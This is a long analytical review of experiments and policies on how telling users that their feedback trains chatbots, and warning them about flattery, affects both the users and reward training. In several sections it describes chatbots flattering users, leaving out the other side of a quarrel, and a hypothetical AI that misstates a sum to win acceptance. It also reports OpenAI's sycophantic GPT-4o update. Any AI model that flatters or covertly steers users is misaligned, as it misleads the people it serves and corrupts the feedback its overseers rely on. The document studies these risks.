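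The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the purpose of the study was to find out what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some people in each half that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest neither. The songs came up at random throughout, so participants' behaviour could not affect what they heard next.

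Everyone in this study therefore knew that somebody would learn from their behaviour. The experiment varied what they knew about which reactions would count and whether the result would affect them, and both made a difference. People who heard that likes mattered liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that listening time mattered. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages make it about 1.8.) People given neither hint averaged roughly midway between the two.

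Participants who expected recommendations of their own gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these participants gave up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm faster. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, people were as strict when training an AI for others as when training it for themselves. The tasks may explain the difference, since most people have views about how others should be treated but few have a reason to improve a stranger's playlist.

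One objection to the music study is that people who hear that likes matter may click "like" to oblige the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that people who received the instructions about listening time used likes less than people who received no hint, even though those instructions didn't mention likes. Participants who expected recommendations also used controls such as pause and rewind more, which the researchers had never mentioned. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

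The main measure adds likes and dislikes together, so it shows that people gave more feedback, not that their feedback became harsher. This makes it less useful for judging how people's knowledge of the training affects the model. A company that told users their clicks matter might get many more clicks without any change in which replies users favour. Only the ultimatum game provides evidence of a heavier penalty.

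Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in everyday life or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten sessions, and the share it counted as deliberate shaping had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall their own.

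The answers show how much a reaction can differ from an opinion. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up during the study, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid getting a stream of similar ones. Some kept several accounts or used private browsing so that the algorithm would not learn from certain choices.

A chatbot user could do the same. She might enjoy hearing that her sister is to blame and still give the reply a thumbs-down, because she doesn't want a chatbot that always takes her side. Her feedback would then reflect what she wants in the long run instead of what pleased her in the moment. This may be the best argument for training disclosure, since it could lead even people who like being flattered to penalise flattery. But she can only do this if she recognises the flattery.

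### Offers and songs in plain view

In the ultimatum game, the screen shows the full split, for example $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. In the music player, listeners hear the song they are judging, and the songs are chosen at random, so there is no attempt to influence them that they could miss. These experiments show that knowing one's feedback trains an AI can change feedback on things people can perceive, but they don't test whether it changes feedback on influence that people would otherwise miss.

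In a variant of the ultimatum game, suppose the AI has $10 to divide but claims there is only $6, and offers the responder $3. She accepts what looks like an even split, and the AI keeps $7. Telling her that her choice will train the AI may make her stricter about offers that look unfair, but this one looks fair. Stricter responders would accept an honest offer of $3 out of $10 less often, but they would accept the false even split as often as before. An AI that learned from their choices would then have more reason to misstate the sum.

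That outcome depends on the responder not checking how much money there really was. If knowing about the training made her suspicious enough to ask, the lie could start to fail. The existing experiments provide little evidence on this, because participants had nothing to check.

Researchers could test this by combining these designs with the studies of advice on quarrels. They would tell half the participants, chosen at random, that their ratings train the chatbot, and give half of each group a reply that leaves out the other person's side. They would then record each participant's rating, any change in opinion, and whether the participant noticed the omission. They would have to ask about the omission after the rating, because asking people whether something is missing prompts them to look for it.

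If informed participants spotted the omission no more often than uninformed participants but lowered their ratings more when they did, that would match the conditions under which knowledge alone favours covert influence. If they spotted it much more often, disclosure might be enough. The researchers would also need to tell people about the training in a way they couldn't skip, then repeat the experiment with an ordinary consent notice, which most people don't read, to see how much of the effect remains.

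## Experiments with warnings and labels

A person who learns that her feedback trains a chatbot still has to work out what is wrong with its replies. Whether a message helps her do that depends on its content. Training disclosure says that her reactions train the model, while an *AI label* says only that she is talking to a machine. An influence warning says that the system tends to flatter people, and a *reply flag* says that the reply she has just received flatters her.

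The bargaining games in the last section tested training disclosure. Researchers who test AI labels and influence warnings usually want to know whether the message protects the reader. But a developer who trains on the reader's ratings needs to know whether the message changes which replies the reader prefers.

### Banners above a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI label and two warnings about influence. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. As in the earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

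One group saw no banner, while the others saw one above the chat for the whole conversation. The AI label read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The shorter warning was that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The longer warning added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings made participants trust the chatbot's morals and competence a little less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The longer warning also lowered their rating of the quality of its replies (*d* = −0.14).

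Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so it expresses an effect relative to how much people's answers vary. A *d* of −0.14 is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

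Neither warning reliably changed how much participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives *d* for each banner compared with no banner, with the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) in brackets.

| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
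| Shorter warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Longer warning | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

### How much a warning might still have helped

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. To tell these apart, Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that they would conclude a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the favourable end of its interval fell short of 0.15.

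By that rule, the longer warning had no meaningful benefit for people's willingness to repair the relationship, because its best case is 0.09. The same is true of the AI label, at 0.14, but the shorter warning is inconclusive, at 0.17. Both warnings are inconclusive for reducing how much people felt they were in the right, with best cases of reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, and the AI label is right at the threshold. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its data support, because the experiment doesn't rule out a small reduction in that feeling.

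The contrast between changed perceptions and unchanged influence is also weaker than it looks. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and participants' sense of being in the right by 0.09, which was not. The two estimates are nearly equal, and the fact that only one is significant doesn't establish that the effects differ.

The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely. If the standard deviation of people's answers was 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, which is a guess, the best case of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points. In the earlier live-chat experiment, people whose chatbot approved of their behaviour felt 1.03 points more in the right than people whose chatbot disapproved. The best case would offset less than a third of that difference.

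Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings did so little. People may have assumed that flattery works on others but not on them, or the warning may have given them a false sense of understanding the chatbot, which can make people rely on it more. The third suggestion, which fits their measurements best, is that the influence may come from feeling understood, validated and cared for instead of from any judgment about the chatbot's reliability. Participants who saw a warning felt this as much as those who didn't. They also cite earlier research in which flattery affected people who recognised it as insincere.

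### Lower ratings and the same ranking

Training depends on how replies compare with one another. Suppose raters would give a flattering reply 5.5 out of 7 and a frank one 5.0, and a banner lowers both ratings by 0.2. The flattering reply is still half a point ahead, at 5.3 to 4.8, and a rater who has to choose between the two still chooses it.

The exponential formula gives the same answer. Subtracting a fixed amount *c* from every reward multiplies both every reply's term and the divisor Z by exp(−*c*/β), so the factors cancel and the trained model is unchanged.

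A warning therefore helps only if it lowers the ratings of influencing replies more than those of other replies. In the invented units used earlier, suppose flattery earns 0.2 more reward than frank advice and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery over frankness by exp(4), or about 55. If a warning lowers both rewards by 0.1, the factor stays at 55, but if it lowers only the reward for flattery by 0.1, the factor falls to about 7.

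There are exceptions, because some developers compare a model's output with an alternative that nobody rates. Cursor's model earns zero for making no suggestion, so a banner that made programmers accept fewer suggestions of every kind would train it to make fewer suggestions. A chatbot usually has no such alternative because it has to reply. Equal drops in how much people like replies may also produce unequal drops in thumbs-up clicks. If people click only when they like a reply enough, a small drop would mainly affect clicks on replies they had barely liked enough before.

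All participants in the banner experiment talked to the same sycophantic model, so Ibrahim and colleagues could measure how much the warnings lowered ratings of flattery, but not how much they would have lowered ratings of frank advice. To measure both, researchers would need four groups to test a flattering and a frank chatbot, each with and without a banner. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for about 700 people per group, which gave them a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between two groups. Comparing two such differences doubles the variance, so detecting a gap of 0.15 between them would take about 1,400 people per group, or 5,600 in all.

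A warning could also improve the model, through better feedback, without protecting the person who reads it. The user who quarrelled with her sister might read the banner, recognise the flattery and mark the reply down, but still feel that she was in the right. Or a warning could protect her without improving the model, if it made her resist the chatbot's advice but didn't change which replies she enjoyed.

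### Warnings about a writing assistant

People can also absorb an opinion from an AI that never talks to them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study of opinionated writing assistants, ran two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote short essays on contested issues. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

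In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some of them saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. They could accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. These people ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift was larger than among people who read the same arguments as a list before writing, and it appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

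The second experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some weeks later, they wrote about the issue with help from GPT-4. The researchers told some of them before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion.

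Dolan gives no effect sizes for the warnings, and an experiment with 1,097 people divided among several groups and four topics could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the researchers had expected the warnings to work, because most people in the first experiment hadn't recognised the bias and pointing it out seemed enough.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues don't know why warning people about the assistant didn't protect them from its influence. One explanation they consider is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have written. If so, distrusting the assistant comes too late, because by the time a person reflects on the issue, the argument is already in her essay in her own words.

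Telling people afterwards has another weakness when their feedback trains an AI, since they may already have given it. It may not change their choices much either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants selected a book and decided whether to keep it, then decided again after the researchers debriefed them. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the condition, and the smallest drop could easily have been chance. These small changes don't show that participants were still being influenced, because a person who learns that someone steered her towards a book may keep it because she wants to read it.

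According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### Warnings that worked

Two other experiments found that a few sentences of warning can make people considerably harder to persuade. In both, the AI argued against what the person believed.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reports two studies with 3,208 Americans. Participants stated a political opinion, had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then stated their opinion again. Before the conversation, some read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that such models may selectively present one side of an issue.

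In the first study, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals. The second used Grok 4.5 and fifteen political questions from a long-running American election survey. Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

The percentage may understate the warning's benefit. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. The chatbot always argued against people with strong views, so some of the change in the group without a warning probably wasn't persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it.

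Participants who read a warning didn't trust generative AI significantly less afterwards. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning made people resist political persuasion specifically, rather than distrust AI in general. But general trust in AI is not a rating of a reply, so the study leaves open the main question for training, which is whether people who had read the warning would have scored a one-sided argument lower than a balanced one.

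In the second study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because a chatbot that disagrees with someone reveals its side in its first message anyway.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a warning's effect depends on the kind of bias it describes. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, tried to talk them out of it over three rounds.

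One group first read a general notice that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. One of these groups also read about the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Among people who read no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about the data alone (23% less than without a message) and by 0.86 points after the warning that included Altman (28% less). Both warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general notice did.

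In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group, but they weren't detectably more dismissive. The warning seems to have given them a reason to make the effort to look for objections.

But the chatbot was correcting mistakes, so resisting it left more people with mistaken beliefs. Without a warning, 34.4% of those who had firmly held the mistaken belief gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. That warning also led people to rate the chatbot as less persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and made them less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again.

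If a developer trained a chatbot on ratings like these, the warning could make sycophancy worse. A person who suspects that a political opponent is behind the chatbot may mark down a truthful correction but not a reply that agrees with her. Suppose the warning lowers the reward for the correction by 0.1 and leaves the reward for agreement unchanged. In the earlier example, training would then multiply the odds of flattery over frankness by about 400 instead of 55. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a chatbot that agreed with people's mistakes, so nobody knows whether the warning would lower one rating and not the other.

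### What a person needs in order to correct herself

Warnings about influence worked against chatbots that contradicted people, but mostly failed against a chatbot that flattered them and an assistant that helped them write. Wilson and Brekke's 1994 requirements for correcting a bias, mentioned earlier, help to explain this pattern. People must be aware of the bias, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to control their response.

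Someone whose chatbot argues against her politics meets most of these requirements before she reads any warning. She can see that it is pushing her to change her mind and in which direction, and she would rather not be wrong. The warning gives her a respectable reason to do what she already wanted to do. She can't judge how strong the influence is, but that may not matter much, because she can resist it by keeping the views she had.

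In the quarrel with her sister, the same user meets fewer of them. She knows from the banner that the chatbot may flatter people, and she even knows that flattery would make her feel more in the right. But she has little wish to correct a judgment she enjoys. And if she came to the chatbot undecided, she has no earlier opinion to keep.

She also has to guess the size of the influence. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that she was in the right, and the chatbot sides with 95% of users who are. If it also sides with 20% of users who are in the wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to 83%, because 95 ÷ (95 + 20) = 0.83. If it sides with 90% of users who are in the wrong, her confidence should rise only to 51%. A warning that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong is true in both cases, so a sensible reader could end up at either number.

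Finally, she may not be able to adjust. If the chatbot left out her sister's side of the story, she could know that it tends to do so and still not know the missing facts.

Wilson and Brekke's review gives little reason to expect warnings to have a consistent effect. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib (2010), they report that making people aware of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes changed nothing, and sometimes led people to correct too little or too much. For example, people who have the idea of kindness in mind usually judge a stranger to be kinder. When they realise that something arbitrary put the idea there, they often judge the stranger to be less kind than they otherwise would.

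Like the overly suspicious raters described earlier, raters who correct too much would mark down a chatbot even when it is right to agree with them.

### Flags on single replies

Williams-Ceci wondered whether her warnings failed because people need to see them in the moment, next to the biased suggestion. A flag on the reply itself would appear there, and a user who saw "this reply leaves out your sister's side" wouldn't have to decide whether a general tendency applied to the advice she was reading.

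The closest existing evidence comes from labels on false news. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Martel and Rand (2024), who found that fact-checkers' warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Each label applies to one claim that somebody has checked. Ibrahim and colleagues expect flattery to be harder to discount than false news because it concerns the user's view of herself. Flattery is also harder to check, since a program that reads the conversation has only her account of the quarrel.

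Flagging individual replies has a clear advantage for training, because even a rater who trusts the flags blindly will lower her ratings of only the flagged replies. A banner looks the same above every reply, so it can change the ranking only if the rater applies its warning more to some replies than to others.

The result therefore depends on what the flags catch. In the earlier arithmetic, informed raters with a penalty of 0.5 stop rewarding covert influence once they notice it 40% of the time, and they notice 5% of it unaided. If they believe every flag, the flags have to catch about 37% of covert replies to reach 40%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.37 is roughly 0.40. Flags that catch obvious praise but miss selective facts would leave the covert reply with its whole advantage. Even perfect flags would not be enough with uninformed raters, whose penalty is smaller than the gain.

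A developer who can build a program that catches 37% of covert replies could more directly subtract a penalty from the reward for those replies, without asking the rater. Shapira and colleagues propose something similar for agreement. This works whether or not raters read the flags, believe them or mind the flattery. But as with the flags, training can still favour whatever the program misses.

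## What users are told and what they know

In the experiments, researchers decided who learned about the training and who saw a warning. Other users have to rely on notices, settings and what they pick up from the news. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Many regular users don't know that their conversations can train a model, and nobody seems to have measured how many know that their reactions can also train one.

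Researchers have studied a similar problem on social media. *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) found that more than half of the 40 Facebook users it studied didn't know an algorithm was choosing which posts they saw. Some had concluded that friends whose posts never appeared were hiding them on purpose. Months after learning about the algorithm, participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control. Chatbot users almost certainly know they are dealing with an algorithm, but they may not know that their feedback helps train it.

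### What people know about their conversations

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. When asked whether the chatbot's parent company used people's inputs to build a new version that gives better responses, 35.8% said yes, 10.5% said no, and 53.8% didn't know. Fewer knew about opting out: 14.1% said it was possible, 9.4% said it wasn't, and 76.5% didn't know.

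The largest group of participants didn't know the answer to the question about training, and a "no" could be correct. Two thirds of the participants used chatbots at work, and OpenAI, whose ChatGPT nearly all of them used, doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Someone who had opted out could also truthfully say no.

A newer American survey, DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 adults, had similar results but is weaker evidence. It found that 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo is a search company that sells its own private chat service, and PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* cautions that a competitor of the big AI companies chose the framing. The sample included people who don't use chatbots, and the published results omit the exact question. If the question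 stated the fact and asked whether people knew it, some would have claimed knowledge they didn't have. So the remaining 47% can't be compared with the British 36% to show that awareness has grown.

People who know about training are often unsure how to stop it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants broadly understood that companies use their data to improve models, but some doubted that the opt-out switch prevented this. The switch itself made some of them worry about training. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used chatbots' privacy controls and many misunderstood what opting out would do.

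### Words and reactions

Both surveys asked about what people type. A person can answer correctly while imagining that the model learns from her messages much as it learned from books. That would explain why users in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) mainly feared that human reviewers would read their conversations, or that the model would memorise private details and repeat them to strangers. Someone with these fears might take her sister's name out of a message, but she would have no reason to think about whether her long, grateful reply rewards the chatbot's flattery.

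No large survey seems to have asked whether people know that a thumbs-up, a long conversation or a return visit the next day can serve as a reward. A survey could easily ask, "If you keep chatting after a reply, could that change how the chatbot answers other people?"

The closest evidence is about people who had already chosen to give feedback. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, 152 of whom had added written comments to a rating. Asked to pick their main reason from a list, these 152 most often chose to "contribute to AI development". Those who chose it apparently expected their feedback to affect the AI, although a person could choose that answer while imagining an engineer reading bug reports. The respondents were also early users, and 41% of the whole sample had worked with AI or data-science tools before trying ChatGPT.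 Among 78 respondents who hadn't given feedback through the interface, about a third said they didn't know they could, though they could still have given implicit feedback.

More recent tests show that people understand the same feedback button differently. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the shopping site eBay and watched 13 of its users try a feedback form. Some immediately understood that their feedback could help train a model, while others doubted that anyone would read it. When the researchers asked them to imagine a serious problem, such as a harmful reply, some skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for a way to report it, particularly if they saw the buttons as a simple vote, so a company that trained only on thumbs would miss those complaints.

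The British 36% cannot go straight into the earlier arithmetic, because the share of users who react as informed raters could be far lower. Knowing in general that companies use people's chats is different from being reminded in every round of a bargaining game, and Treiman and colleagues found that people who agreed to training without reading the details behaved much like people who had never heard of it. If the 36% did all react as informed raters and everyone else was uninformed, the average penalty would be about 0.24, well above the tipping point of 0.13, and training would favour covert over overt influence by about 5 to 1.

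What users know about training could also differ with the kind of feedback they give. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were somewhat more likely to leave thumbs ratings, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments. Explicit feedback may therefore come disproportionately from people who know something about training, while implicit feedback comes from everyone who uses the product.

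### What the companies' notices tell users

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies and help pages from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default. The six include Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and had asked users to opt in until it changed its policy in autumn 2025. A user who wanted OpenAI's full rules had to read at least six documents.

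The table compares four of the developers. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic also use the companies' 2026 notices, while those for Google and Meta rely only on King and colleagues' reading and may be out of date.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumers' chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lets users opt out | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No clear route |
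| Lists users' feedback as training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

Google's entry is unclear because King and colleagues say in their summary that it offers an opt-out, but write elsewhere that it gives users no clear way to opt out. PPC Land adds that since December 2025 Meta has also used conversations with its chatbot to personalise content and advertising, again with no opt-out. Users who have heard about either this or the training may not realise that the other is a separate use.

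A rating can change what a company may do with a conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation when a consumer rates a reply. For its commercial products, Anthropic treats a rating as permission to train on the chat, stores the chat for up to five years, and removes the link to the customer's identity before using the feedback.

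A customer called o.auth switched training off, moved to a new account and noticed thumbs buttons that the old account didn't have. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth asked whether the buttons meant that OpenAI was using the conversations for training. Under OpenAI's current notice, pressing a button affects whether a conversation is used for training, but the presence of the buttons doesn't.

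This gives privacy-conscious users a reason not to give feedback. Suppose the user who quarrelled with her sister has opted out of training, notices the flattery and wants to rate the response poorly. She can't do that without letting OpenAI train on everything she wrote about her family. If people who guard their data also tend to be alert to manipulation, which nobody seems to have checked, these terms discourage feedback from some of the users best placed to correct the model.

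The notices are less informative about implicit feedback. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through "further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. That would be true whether the company used the conversations as examples of good writing or rewarded replies that kept people talking. King and colleagues sorted the developers' training data into eight sources, including chats, uploaded files and user feedback, but had no separate category for behaviour such as ending a chat or coming back the next day. Their comparison therefore doesn't show which companies learn from such behaviour or which disclose it.

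Even explicit feedback buttons often come without an explanation. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Most gave no indication of how it would be used, such as whether it would train a model for everyone or only adjust recommendations for that user. Where a form did explain, the text usually appeared after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote, so the explanation came too late to inform it. Links marked "Learn more" usually led to general policies that rarely covered feedback.

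Frik and colleagues recommend that companies explain how they will use feedback. They also recommend promising users a personal benefit, such as better recommendations, instead of "model improvements". That may bring in more ratings. But on many forms, a sentence about improving the model is the closest thing to a disclosure that feedback is used for training. A company that replaced that sentence with a promised benefit, without explaining how it uses feedback, would leave its raters knowing less.

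### What the law requires companies to say

Data-protection law entitles raters to only a general account of how their feedback is used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires companies to tell people in clear and plain language why they are collecting personal data, when they collect it. A rating linked to someone's account is personal data, so a company that trains on it has to state that purpose, but it does not have to explain what a particular click will teach the model. The regulation's duty to explain the logic of automated decisions is aimed at decisions with serious effects on the person, such as refusing a loan. California's privacy law also makes companies list the kinds of data they collect and their purposes. King and colleagues note that people rarely read the privacy policies that contain this information.

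Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty does not cover whether users know that their feedback trains the AI, or whether they can notice the influence they reward. It amounts to an AI label, which had no detectable effect in the experiment with banners.

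California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A break might help someone notice how a conversation has affected her, but the law doesn't require operators to point out any influence or to disclose that they train on people's reactions. Before passing the bill, legislators removed restrictions on features that encourage people to use the chatbot more. Those restrictions came closer to addressing the problem of rewarding long conversations.

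### A ban on some covert influence

Only the AI Act's ban on manipulation deals directly with influence that people can't perceive, and it prohibits that influence rather than helping people notice it. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the Act's preamble, this includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so a warning banner wouldn't automatically make a manipulative system lawful.

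The technique breaks the law only if it materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Distortion counts whether it is the system's objective or only its effect. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, and gives the gaming of human feedback in training as an example. The ban can therefore cover manipulation that arises because training selects for it.

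The ban would probably still not cover the quarrel with the sister. Leaving out the sister's side might count as a deceptive technique, and the user might have apologised if she had read a balanced reply. But the lack of an apology is unlikely to count as significant harm by itself. The ban would be more likely to apply if a chatbot had cut a vulnerable person off from her family over several months, or encouraged her to hurt herself. Most everyday flattery is too mild for the ban, even if training spreads it to millions of conversations.

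A breach would also be hard to prove. Someone would have to show that the technique changed people's decisions, and a single user can't tell whether it changed hers. The best evidence is probably in the company's own tests of different versions of the chatbot.

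## What user feedback has selected in deployed systems

Companies publish few of their tests. The published accounts, mainly from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, show that people have rewarded flattery, cheerfulness and sometimes the confirmation of false beliefs. They show much less about influence that nobody noticed, because companies usually investigate a problem only after somebody notices it.

### The GPT-4o update

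OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said on May 2 that the update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

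OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests found and why it went ahead with the release, but its explanation of what caused the sycophancy is tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

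The explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores flattery 0.2 below frank advice, and that each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.08. Any one change leaves flattery 0.12 below, any two leave it 0.04 below, and all three put it 0.04 above. A developer who tested each change separately would find that training still discouraged flattery, and would first see the problem in the combined model.

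### Good test results and an uneasy feeling

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also used in training. If users give flattery thumbs-ups it doesn't deserve, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and the result looks like an improvement in a test based on the same ratings. Such a test can show that the training worked, but not that the reward was bad.

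OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before release. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The numbers were favourable, though, and OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it would in future block releases because of such impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.

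The testers knew they were judging a model, and they partly noticed what was wrong with it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the users whose clicks supplied the reward knew what they were for, and the surveys described earlier suggest many wouldn't have known. After the release, many users noticed the flattery too, and their feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend.

The number of users may partly explain why they liked the model in the test but objected to it a few days later. If one user in a thousand objects strongly, a test with 10,000 users includes ten of them, too few to noticeably change the average, but a release to 100 million users reaches 100,000 of them. A person in an A/B test also sees only one version and may not know that another exists, whereas once everyone had the new model, people could compare its replies with those others were getting and with what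 ChatGPT had told them a week before.

This was mostly overt influence. The outcome resembles the rows of the earlier table in which raters barely penalise flattery, so training favours it. It doesn't test the prediction that harsher raters would push a model towards covert influence. The update may also have increased covert influence, since a reply that fuels someone's anger is harder to recognise as influence than lavish praise is, but OpenAI reported no measurements of this.

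### How Reddit users recognised flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined what members of a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT wrote about sycophancy between July and December 2025. The researchers searched for 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 people.

Some users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases, such as an opening line that called an ordinary question brilliant. To find out whether ChatGPT was agreeing with them too readily, they put the same question to other chatbots or checked the answer against books and search engines. They also tested it on things they already knew, such as by proposing a weak business idea to see whether it approved. When they rephrased a question to favour the opposite answer, ChatGPT switched to that answer.

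None of these methods requires people to notice a change in their own minds. Each gives the user a second answer to compare with the first, which the shoppers in the stockings experiment never had. ChatGPT's praise convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user lost that confidence only when other people began pointing out how sycophantic the chatbot was.

Comparisons from memory are less reliable. Another user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April and became too agreeable after May. This is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI reported, unless the user meant the version in use before April 24.

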